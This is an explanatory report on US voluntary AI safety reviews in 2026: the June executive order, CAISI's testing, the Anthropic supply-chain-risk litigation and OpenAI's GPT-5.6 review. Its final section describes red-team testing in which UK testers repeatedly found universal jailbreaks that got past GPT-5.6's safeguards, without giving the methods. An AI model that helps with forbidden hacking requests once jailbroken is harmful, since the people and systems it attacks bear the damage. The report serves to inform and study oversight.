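# How voluntary AI safety standards and government reviews affect frontier developers: compliance, release timing and strategy

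## How a frontier model reaches the public, and where government now steps in

Voluntary AI safety standards are commitments and procedures that AI companies accept without being legally required to, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, showing it to a government laboratory before selling it, or temporarily withholding it from some customers. They became the US federal government's main way of dealing with the most capable models on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the June order). The order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a government review that developers may join and includes a clause against compulsory licensing. It concerns only a handful of frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The American ones that matter most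 here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX.

### The stages of a release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. The developer runs text, code and images through the model for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A second, shorter round of training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests. The chief executive and the heads of research decide when a run starts and how much computing power it may use. The company spends heavily on a run and cannot sell the model until it ends, so the people involved want to get to the next stage.

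Internal testing begins during training, on intermediate copies of the model. Staff measure what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions about pathogens, and they try to provoke it into behaving badly. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. They also build filters and other safeguards that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Companies differ in who gives final approval. Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive is therefore responsible for both revenue and the judgement that the model is safe enough. A finished model earns nothing until it is released, and a rival may release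 a better one within months.

Meanwhile, the company's own engineers have often started using the model. Internal deployment (a developer's use of a model for its own work before or without releasing it) needs no outsider's consent. Research managers decide which staff get access and which internal systems the model may touch. Developers gain considerably from this, because a model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up work on its successor, and daily use reveals faults that prepared tests miss. Internal deployment also makes release less urgent, since a developer can benefit from a strong model for months while nobody outside knows it exists.

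Next comes a preview, in which the company's managers choose a few customers to use the model under contract. The company gets early revenue and hears the complaints of demanding users. If the model is good at breaking into computers, a preview also lets banks, utilities and software makers search their own systems for security flaws before attackers have the same tool. Opening a model to a few approved customers first and to everyone later is called a staggered release.

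Top management sets the date, price and form of a model's general release. Usually the company keeps the model on servers it controls, and customers send requests to it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters. General release brings in most of the revenue and lets customers compare the model with its rivals.

A company that runs its model on its own servers keeps control after release. Its staff can watch for misuse, tighten filters, close accounts, replace the model with a retrained version or switch it off. Each of these steps reduces revenue and irritates customers, but also lowers the chance of harm, lawsuits or new legislation. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't stop the old copies from running.

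### The government bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American military's agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. Under the June order, its director decides which models have exceptional hacking ability. The Office of the National Cyber Director is a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to oversee the executive branch's response to new cyber problems, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before release and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

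CAISI has the longest public record of testing on the American side. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often hand over versions with weakened or missing safeguards. This makes the tests more informative, because an evaluator whose request is refused learns about the filter but little about what the model could do for someone who got past it.

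Four weeks later, Trump's June order gave the job of building the new review to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only among the officials they must consult. CAISI's position then became less settled. In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the National Cyber Director and the head of the science office. In November, an Associated Press investigation, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that CAISI had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.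 UK AISI has published more of what its testers find, including a public report on two years of test results, which the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) summarises.

### Three instruments, and where they act

In a release review, a government body tests a model before the developer offers it widely. CAISI's agreements provide for one form of review, and the June order provides for another, in which a developer gives the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. Neither results in a permit. Both give officials information about upcoming models, and developers may use the findings to fix problems before release.

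The second instrument, a security benchmark, is a test with a threshold that decides whether a model, or the protection around it, needs special treatment. Suppose an agency gives a model 50 break-in tasks and sets the threshold at 30. A model that solves at least 30 gets a label that triggers further steps. Under the June order, the label is "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose hacking ability the NSA finds to be above a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but hacked poorly would not count as covered.

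An access rule sets which customers, countries or people may use a model, and when. The June order contains the beginnings of one. It lets developers work with the government to choose trusted partners, the organisations that can use a covered frontier model before general release. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the order has no criteria for choosing them. By July, the talks between officials and companies also covered access abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stan's (2026) *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

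In the June order the three instruments form a sequence. The benchmark determines which models qualify for the review, the review comes before the preview, and the access rule shapes the preview itself. Set against the stages of a release, and with the CAISI agreements added, the American arrangements look like this:

| Stage | What the company decides | Where the US government can act |
|---|---|---|
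| Training | Start and size of the run | Security benchmark: a developer can ask whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model |
| Internal testing | Whether the safeguards suffice | Release review: tests by CAISI; up to 30 days of government access to a covered frontier model |
| Internal deployment | Which staff and systems work with the model | No step in the June order |
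| Preview | First customers | Access rule: developer and government choose trusted partners together |
| General release | Date, price, form | No step in the June order |
| Withdrawal or repair | Whether to patch, restrict or switch off | CAISI can test again after release; no step in the June order |

The 30 days are counted back from the preview for trusted partners, not from general release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else. If a developer skips the preview and goes straight to general release, the order provides no date to count from. It also doesn't cover internal deployment, although a model with exceptional hacking ability may already have been in use inside the company for weeks.

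Officials may have closed some of these gaps in the August framework, which carries out the June order, but hardly anyone outside can tell because the benchmarks and thresholds are secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Public knowledge of the American system therefore rests on the order's text, press reports and what companies choose to disclose.

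### Dates

- **July 2023.** Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise the Biden White House that they will test their models, partly through outside experts, before release.
- **May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks.
- **January 2025.** Trump repeals President Biden's executive order on AI, which had obliged developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* counts the end of Biden's AI policies among Trump's first acts on returning to office.
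- **April 2026.** Anthropic limits its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signs the June order and gives agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review.
- **August 2026.** The administration completes the August framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirms this two days later without giving any details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
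- **29 September 2026.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summed it up.
- **3 December 2026.** The White House announces the first deadlines under the Accord, on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

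### Compliance, timing and strategy

These instruments could change a frontier developer's conduct in three ways. The most obvious is compliance: whether companies do what they have promised and what officials have asked. In the week of the June order, OpenAI said it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). That is a statement of intent, and evidence of compliance would be a model delivered to the testers on a known date and in a state that made the test worthwhile.

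A government review can take up to 30 days, but the delay it adds depends on when it starts. A review that runs alongside the company's own testing may add no delay, whereas one that starts when the model is ready adds its full length. Companies also postpone releases for their own reasons, so a late release is weak evidence that a government caused the delay.

Strategy covers decisions a company makes long before a launch: which abilities to train for, whether to keep a model in-house, whether to publish its parameters, and how many people to assign to work with government testers. The effects on these decisions may be the largest, but they are also the hardest to observe because companies seldom publish the plans they dropped.

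## What "voluntary" means when a government asks

People call an act voluntary when no law requires it, when nobody will punish a refusal, or when refusing has no practical downside. A company can have one of these freedoms without the others. A restaurant owner, for example, has no legal duty to host the mayor's fundraiser and may be sure that no one will fine him for declining, but he may still agree because the mayor's office picks the caterers for city hall. The June order describes its review as voluntary, and officials and companies have repeated the word since, usually without saying which freedom they mean.

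### What the June order rules out

Section 3(c) of the June order, in the text the White House published, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, releasing or distributing AI models. Officials therefore can't use the review to make a developer wait for their approval. A developer that skips the review doesn't violate the order or face a fine under it.

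Section 3(c) only governs how to interpret section 3. It withholds a power but doesn't stop officials from using powers they have under other laws. Section 5(a) preserves the authority Congress has given to government departments, so the Commerce Department kept its export controls and the Pentagon (the Department of War) kept its procurement powers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable right against the government, so a developer who thought officials were running a licensing system in disguise couldn't sue for a breach of section 3(c) and would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution. A later president could also repeal the order, as Trump did with Biden's.

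Lawyers who advise AI companies saw the gap at once. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use the timing of reviews to impose "soft mandates" or to extract concessions. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, described a kind of pressure that needs no official at all. When most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become the standard of care, meaning the level of caution that people expect from a responsible company. Suppose a criminal uses an unreviewed model to shut down a hospital. The developer will then have to explain to customers, and perhaps to a jury, why it skipped a test that its rivals accepted. (Some statutes also hold companies to safety promises they have published, but that is a duty to keep one's own word, not to grant a request from Washington.)

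### The levers a government keeps

The government is a large customer that can stop buying. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Far more money depends on the government indirectly, because defence contractors build AI models into what they sell. Anthropic told the court that a full ban on business with agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

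Export controls apply even to companies with no federal contracts. They let the Commerce Department decide which foreigners may have a technology. In June 2026 the department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline, as Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Of all the levers, export controls affect a release most directly, because they apply to the model itself rather than to the developer's other dealings with the government.

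Officials can also try to compel a company to supply the government. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide its models without the usage limits the company wanted.

Criminal enforcement gives the government less leverage over developers than it seems to. Section 4 of the June order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it doesn't mention developers who decline a review. Ropes & Gray pointed out that a company running autonomous AI agents could still face liability if an agent enters someone else's system without authorisation. Frontier developers run many such agents, so they have some reason to want prosecutors' goodwill. Trump also made one open threat in February, when he promised Anthropic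 "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products.

Finally, Congress could make the voluntary review compulsory. By August 2026 lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Legislation could also benefit developers. In March the White House had recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard for AI, which many developers would prefer to different rules in each state. A company that hopes to influence such a law has a reason to stay on good terms with the people drafting it.

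### The supply chain risk label

Three months before the June order, the Pentagon used its harshest form of pressure on Anthropic for refusing a request that no law required it to meet. Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that its models weren't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance.

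On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act or designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because the supplier might tamper with them. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March.

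The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of the announcement, and the Treasury and the State Department soon followed. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

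Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
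| Early ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks the label and both bans for the time being | 8 April: the court declines to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Still open | Government's appeal against the March ruling, which a higher court put on hold in April | Anthropic's request of 13 October for a rehearing |

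Judge Lin held that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, in which it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. But the evidence showed that the company can't access, change or switch off a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. A senior Pentagon official also weakened the government's case by writing to Anthropic's chief executive, the day after the formal decision, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, but in her view the government may not brand a supplier a saboteur for criticising it.

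The D.C. Circuit majority accepted much of what Lin had rejected. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The dispute was largely over the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile actors and requires bad intent. The majority read the word as meaning only skilful arrangement or control, so a supplier's actions matter regardless of its motives, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that this reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association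 that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, shares her concern.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 defines the risk as an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which is hard to apply to an American company arguing over contract terms. The 2018 law uses the word "manipulate", which could more easily cover such a company. The judges also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's judgement about security.

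The argument for the Pentagon's position is that an army can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to how the army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying, and that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. That answer works well for the Pentagon's own purchases but less well for subcontractors, who could keep building Claude into military products unless the Pentagon told them to stop.

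By 20 November the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it up, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Civilian agencies may still use it, and GSA restored access on 3 April, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors may also use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but Anthropic can lose some of these sales too, because some contractors may decide that keeping two sets of tools isn't worth the trouble. After the September ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggested that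 contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Anthropic's rehearing petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). But the government's own defence may be the most relevant statement for a company wondering whether it can safely refuse a request. The government told Judge Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without any public comment. Lin didn't believe this, but if it is true, a quiet refusal would have been enough to bring on the label.

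Declining a release review still differs from insisting on limits in a military contract, and neither court has ruled on declining a review. Even on the majority's broad reading, it would be hard to argue that a developer manipulates a product by not letting officials test it. The Pentagon could more easily refuse to buy untested models, and even Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its suppliers.

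### Two firms, one request

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, finish equally capable models on the same day. An official calls both and politely asks them to delay release for three weeks. Waiting would cost each $100 million in sales. Alder earns $3 billion a year from federal agencies and their contractors, while Birch earns nothing from them.

Alder's chief executive thinks refusing has a one-in-ten chance of costing the company a year of government business. That is an expected loss of $300 million, three times the cost of waiting, so Alder waits. Birch has no government business to lose, so it releases its model. Neither company has a legal duty to wait. The official made no threat and may not have had one in mind, but Alder's government business still makes refusing a bad bet.

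Alder's decision depends heavily on how likely its managers think officials are to retaliate. At these figures the break-even chance is one in thirty, so if they thought the chance was one in a hundred, they would release the model too. This is why the way some officials treat one company in February can affect how other companies respond to a friendly request from different officials in July. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar action against them without any prior findings or process.

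Birch is also less independent than it looks. If it has customers abroad, the Commerce Department can restrict its exports. If it rents computers from a cloud company with Pentagon contracts, a ban like the one Hegseth announced in February would force that company to choose between Birch and the military. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban, but Anthropic waited 27 days for the order that first blocked it and six months for the final judgment. A three-week hold would have ended before the first ruling, so even an unlawful threat can delay a release.

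### Does the US have an informal licensing regime?

Critics of the administration argue that it built a licensing system while denying that it had one. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Anthropic's Mythos model, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" made from existing legal powers. Roytburg and Nolan quoted both. Ball has taken a side in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, joining a brief that supported the company in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

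Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A licence is any official assent that a company can't in practice do without before it sells a product, whether or not a law requires that assent.
2. Officials now ask or order developers to limit who gets their strongest models, and when.
3. A developer that goes ahead without their assent risks losses so large that it won't try.
4. Officials publish no criteria for these decisions and offer no appeal.

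The first three premises together amount to licensing, and the last makes it informal. Critics worry most about the last, because officials who aren't bound by a published rule can favour one company over another, and the company that loses out has nowhere to complain.

Officials asked OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 first to a small group of government-approved customers. Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* later cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for general release. In July 2026, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that developers take part in tests and meetings by choice. The official said decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies", and cited the June order's clause against licensing.

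In this reply, the official denies the third premise, that developers need official assent. The official also uses a narrower idea of permission than the one in the first premise, by treating the lack of a legal requirement as settling the question. The official did not dispute that the government makes requests, but if there is no permission to grant, developers have no decision to appeal. Ball and Iwry reject the step from "no law requires it" to "the company decides", and they can do so without disputing what section 3(c) says.

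The White House reply is too strong if it covers all frontier models, since foreigners lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because the government required it, not because Anthropic chose it. The reply is much easier to defend if it covers only reviews under the June order, where the critics' third premise has little support. Anthropic received its label in a dispute over military use, months before the review existed. OpenAI agreed to what officials asked, but it may have had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability" and described its own case as voluntary. The first remark could mean that OpenAI expected a longer delay if it refused, or that it thought the bargain was sensible. The regime is also rather small, consisting of two interventions in one month, one an order and the other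 a request.

The best evidence would come from a developer openly refusing a request and releasing its model anyway. If it kept its contracts and export rights, the third premise would be in doubt, especially if it did a lot of business with the government. If it soon received an export order or lost contracts without a separate reason, the critics would have a strong case. The June episodes can't provide this evidence, because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic was under an order.

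Comparing companies would also help show why they accept reviews. If firms like Birch accept them as readily as firms like Alder, fear of losing federal business probably isn't the main reason, though shared exposure to export controls could still be. Internal records could provide stronger evidence. An email in which an official mentions contracts or export controls while asking for a delay would support Ball and Iwry, as would a passage in the August framework that attached consequences to declining a review. A record of officials accepting a refusal and taking no further action would support the White House.

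## Release reviews: how they work and what the first one did

### The procedure in the June order

A developer that accepts a review under the June order goes through four steps. Section 3(b) of the White House's published text covers the first three, and the last is up to the company.

1. The developer asks the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. It can ask while the model is still under development. The NSA's director decides, using a classified threshold, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
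2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it sees fit.

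The order leaves a lot open. It sets no minimum for the testing period of "up to 30 days", so a developer could provide a model for only a few hours and still comply. The NSA's director has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and that decision could take longer than the testing. The testers don't have to give a verdict, and the order doesn't provide for extra time if they find something alarming on the last day. Officials may have settled these points in the unpublished August framework.

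The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release "to other trusted partners", but news reports often get this wrong. For example, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) described a process in which developers share models 30 days before public release. Suppose a company plans a partner preview for 1 October and a public launch for 1 November. Under the order, the government can get the model on 1 September, whereas the common reading would put this at 2 October, after partners already had it. If the company grants the full 30 days, it therefore needs a testable model two months before its public launch. Public release typically follows the partner phase, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a client guide from the law firm Fenwick, so ordinary customers can wait longer than 30 days.

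### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. That draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, gave the government up to 90 days with a model, counted back from the same point. Technology companies had pushed for 14 days, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026).

The argument for a short window is that a voluntary review delays only the companies that join it. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, accepted that a 90-day window was a real disadvantage in a fast race, since participating labs would ship later than the others. They also called it an open question whether CAISI could review every model that might queue up in that time, noting that developers had recently released six models in three months. They still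 thought the security was worth the delay.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the US was leading China and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, seems to have done the most to change his mind. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. He then called Trump to warn that a voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

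He had some grounds for the worry. A week earlier, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett had suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him. More than 60 conservative figures, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, had also just urged the president to test and approve powerful models before release.

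Accounts of who else lobbied Trump conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that he and Trump spoke only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg's call. Nobody seems to dispute Sacks's part. Not all of the industry opposed the draft, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for it.

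Trump signed the revised order in private twelve days later. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. But the Washington lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only two notable differences: the revised order cut the window from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. That addition followed a fight between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should run the tests.

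The May draft already contained the clause against licensing, word for word, so Sacks won developers a shorter wait but no new legal protection against the licensing system he had warned about. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks might have won the dispute over delay but lost the larger one.

### GPT-5.6, from request to release

OpenAI was the first developer to go through something like this review, before the August framework existed. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the company's next model, GPT-5.6, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). The same day, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would release the model first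 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported.

The request from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office became public on 25 June. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, meaning that it came close to the Anthropic model that had worried officials since April.

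OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June, with 20 partners according to Bloomberg (cited in Quartz, 2026). How much say officials had in choosing them is less clear, because OpenAI described the process in three ways. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company also told Roytburg and Nolan that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. The memo may be the most candid account, since Altman wrote it for employees and not for officials or customers, but he also had a motive to blame Washington for a delay that his staff disliked.

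In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to the limits on customer access it had just accepted. It didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the model from users, businesses and cyber defenders who needed it. Altman did not object to government testing itself, and on 9 July he called it good as long as the process is "understandable, fair and quick", according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*.

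CAISI ran the tests. According to Axios, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, but the White House denied that approval was needed. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told staff to hope for a wait of a "couple of weeks". OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before launch anyway, so the government may have added less than 13 days to the wait.

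The steps only partly match those in the June order:

| Step | June order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | The NSA's director decides, using a classified test | Officials were still building the test; a source called the model "Mythos-like" |
| Government access | Up to 30 days, before partners get the model | Officials previewed its abilities before 26 June; more testing followed before 7 July |
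| Choice of partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI supplied names and officials responded |
| Wider release | Left to the developer | 9 July, after the reported green light |

The largest departure from the order was in the timing of the tests. The order has the government finish testing a model before any partner receives it. With GPT-5.6, at least some of CAISI's testing seems to have happened while 20 partners were already using the model. A serious finding from that testing would have come too late to keep the model from the partners, though still in time to protect the public.

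Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but didn't describe any. A developer usually records such changes in a system card, a published report on a model's abilities and risks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber chapter has results from UK AISI and from Irregular, a private security lab, but no section on CAISI. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 had CAISI sections on both biology and cyber. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reported that in June, between the two cards, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out that month's order. That instruction may or may not explain the gap in OpenAI's card. Outsiders can't check whether CAISI found anything that the other testers had missed, so Altman's remark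 is the main public evidence that the first review changed the model.

### GPT-6 and Gemini 4

Altman expected the next review to be "much smoother". OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, a month after officials finished the August framework. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

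OpenAI rated Astra as riskier than GPT-5.6. Astra was the first model it placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning that the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Yet OpenAI planned to give paying customers access to Astra days after its first users, compared with 13 days after for GPT-5.6.

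One explanation is that the government tested Astra before the preview, as the June order intends, leaving less to do afterwards. Another is that OpenAI had already delayed the model itself. It held Astra back for extra safety testing once it saw that the model might reach the critical level, and even after launch it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Both explanations could be true, and the dates alone can't distinguish between them, so Astra is weak evidence that the new framework speeds up reviews.

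Google's Gemini 4 models followed in the autumn. The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't know whether a Gemini model was covered, or how long any review took, unless Google or the government discloses it.

### What testers can find in a few weeks

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before launch, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards between rounds. In every round, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. They often needed only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its hacking skill. They had also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

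An ordinary criminal would probably need longer than UK AISI to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI could read the reasoning of the program that screens GPT-5.6's answers, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately which attempts the filters had flagged. But OpenAI had put far more computing power into the same search, using over 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks automatically, and the model still wasn't safe from attack. The best jailbreak OpenAI found this way succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after repairs, but UK AISI kept finding others. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

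Measuring what a model can do takes longer. In OpenAI's most open-ended hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, worked on real software for days at a time, so two weeks would fit only a few such runs in sequence. Testers can run copies in parallel, but someone still has to read the results and work out whether a crash is a harmless bug or a step toward a break-in.

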